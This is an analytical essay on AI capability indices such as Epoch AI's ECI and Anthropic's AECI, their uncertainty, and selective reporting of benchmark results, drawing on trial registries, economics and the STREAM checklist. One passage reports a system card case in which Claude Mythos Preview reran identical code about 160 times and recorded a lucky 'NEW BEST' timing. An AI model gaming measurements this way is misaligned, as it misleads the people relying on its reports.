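Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software engineering indices take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimate every model's ability using only the benchmarks in that domain. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

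These indices show strengths only relative to the anchors, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every domain. If GPT-5 were unusually good at mathematics, its mathematics value would still be 150, and other models would look weaker at mathematics than they are. The indices also can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, since Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

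Domain values also need less evidence. Epoch AI requires a model to have scored between 5% and 95% on only two benchmarks in the domain. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly draws a random sample of the model's results, with repeats allowed. When a model has only two results, half of these samples contain the same result twice.

The general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for the cyber index Epoch AI adds 34 and fits all the benchmarks again with its older method. A regulator worried about hacking learns more from this index than from the general one, but the cyber index may lag behind updates to the general index. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber value but no general one to compare it with.

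The four-axis Bayesian index rates models separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests, and it places nine groups of humans on the same axes. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so a single number can't rank people and models correctly on both tests. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on agentic work, and still below experts on abstract puzzles.

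This is much more informative than a general value of 160, but less certain. In four of the ten runs, the calculation produced a different result, which placed the human groups lower on agentic work and the best models still below the average person on abstract puzzles. No leading model had been tested on the benchmarks that define the question-answering axis. Recent models' positions on that axis depend mainly on the assumption that each release improves on the previous one in its family, so if a developer's new model had got worse, it would be placed too high.

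Publishing several numbers also lets developers choose which one to advertise. Suppose a model's values on four axes vary around its general ability with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest of the four will be about 3 points above its general ability, so a developer that advertises only that value gains the equivalent of two and a half months of progress. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's makers mentions a plan to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks. Sceptical readers could then check whether a model keeps its lead without the benchmarks they distrust. But a developer could also search for the subset that most favours its model, and there are about 63 billion ways to choose ten benchmarks from 59.

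### Does a finding survive a change of index?

Researchers who rely on one index can test their conclusions on another. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this in *Frontier Lag*, a study of whether academic papers test up-to-date models. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and, where they had the data, compared each paper's main model with the best one available at the time. They followed Epoch AI's advice to interpret only gaps between models, then repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena's Elo scores and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

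| Finding | Epoch index | Arena Elo | Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The median paper's model is behind the best available one | 10.45 points | still positive | still positive |
| The gap is growing | 4.07 points a year | still positive | still positive |
| The median gap to a stronger model from the same family | 12.63 points | 111.89 Elo | zero |

The third finding disappeared on the Intelligence Index. The finding covers only the 4,014 papers for which the Epoch index ranks another model from the same family higher, so the gap on the Epoch index had to be positive. Only a different index could contradict the finding, and one of the two other indices did. Gringras and Salahshoor can't tell whether the Intelligence Index really rates the models as equal or whether, for example, several versions share one entry.

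Even on the Epoch index, a small change in dates can substantially change the size of the gaps. Of the 4,014 papers, 2,588 compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval the study allows. Moving GPT-4's release by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, excludes that pair and cuts the median gap from 12.63 points to 8.54. Refitting the index matters less here, since the same two models are 13.2 points apart in the September 2026 data. The first finding depends heavily on when the researchers assume each test took place. Among the 746 papers that state a date and have a usable score, the median gap is 3.52 points instead of 10.45. The papers seem to lag behind, but "almost a generation" may be too strong.

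### Why are the newest models' values less certain?

As models approach full marks on a benchmark, small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. Under Epoch AI's equation, the typical error in an ability estimate from one score is

error = 2*s* / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

where *s* is the benchmark's noise level, α its slope and μ the expected score. The table uses a noise level of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1.

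| Expected score | Typical error in index points |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 6.7 |
| 95% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 20.1 |

A score of 99% doesn't show whether a model is slightly or far too good for the test. A new model that scored this high on nearly every benchmark would get no index value, because Epoch AI requires four scores between 10% and 90%.

In the September 2026 data, the 90% interval for GPT-5.1 is 2.3 points wide (148.6 to 150.8), while the one for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide (159.3 to 165.8). Saturation probably explains only part of this difference. GPT-5.1 also scores close to GPT-5, which has no uncertainty because it is an anchor. If the unit of the scale were off by 10%, a model half a point from GPT-5 would move by only 0.05 points, while one 12.5 points away would move by 1.25. Weak old models also have wide intervals, such as Llama 2-7B's, which is about 16 points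 wide.

The uncertainty is large enough to put first place in doubt. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of each other, and each had an interval more than 5 points wide. But overlapping intervals don't prove that models are tied, because some of the error affects them all in the same way. The newer Bayesian method allows a better comparison, because it produces many plausible sets of values and Epoch AI can count how many put one model ahead of another.

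More benchmark results can narrow the interval around a model's score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In the September 2026 data, the model's score is 153.1, with an interval from 151.3 to 155.1. The central estimate fell by 0.9 points, while the upper end of the interval fell by 3.3.

### What belongs beside the number?

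A fair label for Claude Fable 5 would start with the value of 162.5, the interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and the date of the data. It would add that the model is above GPT-5 by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and give the probability that it is really ahead of its closest competitor. It should also show how many scores the value uses, how many of them are between 10% and 90%, and how many came from the developer.

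The label should then compare expected and actual scores on a few benchmarks. The index maker could choose these by a fixed rule, such as taking the three with the largest positive residuals and the three with the largest negative ones, after allowing for each benchmark's noise. All the domain values should appear together, with any missing ones marked, so that a developer can't present the best one as the only one. If the label has room for only one addition besides the interval, that should probably be the negative residuals, since developers have the least reason to publish those themselves.

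## Which reporting rules limit selection without an index, and which does an index need?

An index can combine only published results, so it depends on reporting rules. The table compares four kinds of rule, each of which limits selective reporting even without an index.

| Rule | What it stops | What it costs | How a developer could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the tests before the results are known | Dropping or swapping tests after a poor result | Freedom to use a better test that appears later | Try the tests in private first, or register a vague plan |
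| Publish every test of the finished model | Withholding poor results | Long reports, and the risk of helping attackers | Call a poor run a practice run, or stop it early |
| Have an outside body run a fixed panel of tests | Control over the tests, the settings and the decision to publish | Money, time and access to the model | Train for the panel, or submit a special version |
| Fill in a reporting checklist | Hidden settings and missing context | Staff time | Describe a flattering set of tests very thoroughly |

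A checklist does the least against selection, because it governs how a developer describes a result and not which results it publishes.

### What trial registries achieved

Medical research had a problem with selective reporting long before AI did. A drug trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and days in hospital, and researchers could once publish only the ones that had improved. The United States opened a public registry of trials in 2000, and since 2005 leading journals have expected researchers to register their main outcome before they enrol patients.

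*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since newer treatments also had to improve on better existing care.

Researchers still switched outcomes after registering their trials, but registration let others catch them. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans. Only nine reported their outcomes as planned. Across all 67, researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. A registry therefore also needs someone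 to check reports against it and someone with the power to correct the record.

Registering experiments in advance isn't customary in AI research, and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues don't require it. Registration is also harder to enforce in AI than in drug trials, because a developer can run a benchmark in private, see the results, and register it the next day.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows one way to prevent this among researchers who use language models as tools and could try different settings until they get the result they want. The team first tested 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, it registered the datasets, the configurations and the rules for excluding data, and then applied them to six models that came out later. The team couldn't have seen those models' results before registering,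 because the models didn't exist yet. An index maker could likewise fix its benchmarks before the next generation of models appears. A developer would find this harder to do credibly for its own model, since it can test half-trained versions throughout development.

Index makers should also register their exclusions in advance. Zhu registered the exclusion of benchmarks that newer models might have trained on before dropping them. Dropping them changed the estimated yearly fall in AI prices by 0.49 log points, when the main estimate was 0.73, so someone free to decide afterwards could have chosen the figure they preferred. *Evaluation Cards* includes an entry for plans registered before anyone builds the benchmark, with criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. That would help against benchmarks whose makers pick items to suit one model.

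### Why economists combine their outcomes

Economists who run social experiments also measure many outcomes, and some of them respond by combining the outcomes into an index. Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007) did this in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, a study of an American programme that used a lottery to give poor families vouchers for moving to better-off areas. They grouped related outcomes, such as measures of mental health, and computed

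index = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n*, where *z* = (value − control mean) / control standard deviation

The control group is the families who didn't get a voucher. If a lower value is better, as with distress, the sign of *z* flips. Suppose families with vouchers are on average 0.10 standard deviations above the control group in employment, 0.20 below it in distress and 0.03 below it in physical health. The effect on the index is (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03) / 3 = 0.09.

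Averaging can reveal a broad improvement that is too small to detect in any single outcome. If ten unrelated outcomes each improve by one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), none is significant alone, but their average is 3.2 of its own standard errors above zero.

The index also gives researchers one chance of a lucky finding instead of ten, but only if they choose the outcomes in advance. The table shows how often they would find a significant benefit from a programme that has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes.

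| What the researchers do | Chance of a false benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Test one outcome chosen in advance | 2.5% |
| Test all ten and publish the best | 22% |
| Test an index of all ten | 2.5% |
| Pick the four best after seeing them, and test an index of those | about 40% |

An index of hand-picked outcomes is more misleading than ordinary cherry-picking, because averaging makes the selected flukes look like a precise result. Likewise, an AI developer that combined its favourite benchmarks into an index would have a more convincing number than one that advertised its best score.

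Anderson (2008) refined the method in *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention*, which re-examined three well-known preschool experiments. The programmes had clear benefits for girls but no significant long-term benefits for boys. Anderson's index gives less weight to outcomes that repeat each other:

weights proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**

Here Σ is the table of covariances between the outcomes (correlations, if the outcomes are standardised), Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and **1** is a column of ones. If two outcomes have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is unrelated to both, the pair together gets 51% of the weight, compared with 67% under equal weights. The weights that Lin and Lin used to counter cloned benchmarks also give the pair 51% if its similarity is 0.9.

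Anderson's weights can also be negative. If outcome A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, and B and C have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, the weights on A, B and C are −1, 1 and 1. Doing better on A would then lower the index, which AI developers would not accept.

Social experiments have a big advantage over AI benchmarks because the researchers collect nearly all the outcomes themselves. When a family was missing a few outcomes, Kling and colleagues filled them in with the average for that family's group. That is reasonable when someone skips a survey question, but it would be much too generous to a developer that omitted a benchmark because its score was low.

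### Publishing every test

A duty to publish every test would directly address withheld results, but it needs a definition of a test. Publishing routine checks on half-trained models would make the useful results hard to find, so the duty could reasonably cover only the version the developer releases. Even then, a developer could stop a run after the first hundred questions if the score looked poor and say that the test never took place, so the rule would have to cover every run the developer starts on that version.

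It would also have to cover tests that a developer runs only in part. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, call this "silent subsetting" when the report doesn't mention it. Developers usually run a subset because of cost. The full version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, has 2,294 tasks. But a developer who chooses the subset can pick tasks that raise the score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave eight papers that introduce benchmarks for AI agents an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosing how they ran their tests, while four papers on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. These figures are rough because only one person did the scoring.

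AI models that run experiments can also select results. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code faster. After the real work was done, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in search of a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST", although its own notes gave a typical time of about 7.58. Complete logs show repeated runs that a table of best results omits, so they will matter more as AI systems take over more of the testing.

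Some results shouldn't be public in full, such as a detailed account of where a model's weapons safeguards fail. A developer could still publish the test's name and date, and give the score to a regulator or another body that can confirm it.

A list of the tests a developer ran would be useful even without the scores. Readers could see how many results the developer had to choose from, which they need to know to correct for the selection, and providing the list would take the developer almost no effort.

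### Outside panels

An outside panel avoids most of these problems because it decides what to run and publishes the result whatever it is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. It also recommends that they judge whether a developer's own tests are extensive enough to support its claims, which is harder than rerunning benchmarks.

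A panel can test only what the developer lets it use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its place, most of them science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores because it wasn't obvious how to treat the substituted answers. Neither could test Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. An outside tester also offers little protection if the developer can try many versions and publish one, as Meta's 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena showed.

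### The STREAM checklist

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the construction of the test, the effort to get the model's best performance, the results, a comparison with humans, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, so not all apply to every test.

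Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the three auditors independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three auditors then discussed the marks, settled a few disagreements by vote and invited the companies to object. The auditors had helped to write the checklist, and they say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks.

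OpenAI's report at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for another biological test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Google gave margins of error for a virology test but no scores from human experts, while the other two did the reverse. A developer that copied the best practice from each report would have at least partially met 16 of 23 criteria.

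Some of the omissions affected how dangerous the models looked. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But it used an easier version in which models pick one correct answer. When the test's makers later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report came out before the makers published their preferred method, so this doesn't look like a deliberate choice. Google compared Gemini only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

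All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria. In particular, none gave a sample question, fully described how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or said concretely what results would have led the company to a different conclusion about the risk. Reed and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publicly register, in advance, an "indicative" set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. Developers could still change their minds later, but registration would put some pressure on them. For example, if a company had said that beating human experts on four of six tests would be a warning sign, and its model then beat them on five, the company would have to explain why it wasn't worried.

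A more recent case shows that a company can publish thresholds and then give reasons for not relying on them. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview included thresholds for tests of whether the model could automate AI research. One test measures how much a model can speed up a training program. Its threshold was a factor of 4, and the model reached 52. The model passed nearly all the thresholds, as other recent models had, so Anthropic no longer used them for its decision. It relied mainly on a senior employee's judgement that the model couldn't replace its researchers. That judgement may well have been right, but outsiders had no result to check it against.

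Nobody seems to have repeated the STREAM audit on newer reports. The closest study is *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), in which two outside coders examined 41 documents, about half of them released by AI organisations and half research papers. Only 13% of the documents stated how much effort the testers had put into getting good results from the model. The coders often disagreed about the same document, and their median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about whether a checklist item applied, and less about what the document said. A regulator that wanted to punish incomplete checklists would have the same difficulty deciding which items applied.

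None of STREAM's criteria covers tests that a developer ran but didn't report, so a company could meet every criterion for three tests with favorable results and leave out a fourth test.

### An index run by a developer

Anthropic controls the pool for the AECI, its version of the Epoch index. According to the Mythos Preview card, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. To check whether its progress is speeding up, Anthropic picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one line to the index values before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the method, lists the results for three breakpoints.

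| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio is the least reliable because it depends on a line through only two models. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty comes from the choice of benchmarks. It says it used the ones it normally tracks, and admits that this is also a form of selection. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* adds that Anthropic may train harder for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the index.

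Anthropic then changed the pool, estimating the value for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations, where earlier launches had used 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the values for older models, again read off a plot, had also shifted. With the new values, the post's estimate of Mythos Preview's time horizon fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8. If the 11 evaluations came from the original 25, there were about 4.5 million ways to choose them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic looked for a favourable set, but outsiders can't rule it out.

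Anthropic kept the index in its system card for Claude Opus 5 and used it again on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree on limits and not pass them until they can monitor their models well enough. OpenAI had suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss does not reflect the gains from later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of the index values from Kaplan's post. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

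Outsiders can check a few of these values against Epoch AI's. Anthropic's index puts OpenAI's o3 at 149 and the October 2024 Claude Sonnet at 133, a gap of 16 points, compared with about 13 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic warns that the two scales aren't directly comparable, but it doesn't seem to be understating o3's performance. This check works only for models that outsiders can test. Readers have to trust Anthropic's results for unreleased models and internal benchmarks.

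METR got a closer look, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic and reviewing internal data, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it didn't have unrestricted access to unreleased models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's index values had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

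This range matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors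 in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

In this case a low number suited the developer better than a high one. If companies adopt limits based on a capability index, they will have a reason to leave out their models' best results. Rules that guard only against exaggeration would miss these omissions. Publishing only the worst four of ten results would lower a model's index value by 0.27 units, as much as publishing only the best four would raise it.

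METR's visit also shows the limits of private access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redaction and describe the kind of evidence that was missing, which is much better than saying nothing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will go further by bringing in evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

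### What the law requires

Current laws mostly cover severe risks rather than ordinary capability benchmarks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might cover a report that omits an alarming test, but the text isn't explicit on this.

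The EU's AI Act is more detailed but mainly informs the regulator. Annex XI requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their evaluation strategies and results, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules, can ask for the documents. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a report on each such model, but publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Neither the Californian nor the European rules require developers to publish a list of every test they ran.

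### What an index of all results needs

An index maker has to fix the pool of benchmarks and their weights before seeing the results, as economists do with their outcome measures. Otherwise, the maker could build a misleading index even from complete data. The maker also shouldn't sell a model, and should announce changes to the pool before applying them, giving the index's values under both the old and new versions.

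The next requirement depends on where the scores come from. If an outside body runs every test on every model, as Artificial Analysis does, the index can include every result from its panel, whatever developers withhold. If the index uses developers' own scores, it needs a public list of every test they started on the released model. Without that list, "all results" means only the results developers chose to publish. Scoring missing results pessimistically can push developers to fill the gaps, but it works much better when the list shows which of the missing tests they started.

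The index also needs a small part of the STREAM checklist: the exact model version, the benchmark version, the number of items and the settings. Lin and Lin's screening of inconsistent benchmarks showed that this information is worth the effort of reporting. The rest of STREAM is valuable for judging a single dangerous capability, but an index doesn't need it.

Epoch AI's index comes fairly close to these conditions, since outsiders supply most of its scores and Epoch doesn't sell models. But it has no list of the tests that developers ran and didn't report, because no such list exists. Anthropic, by contrast, could include every result it has in its own index, but nobody outside the company can see whether it did.
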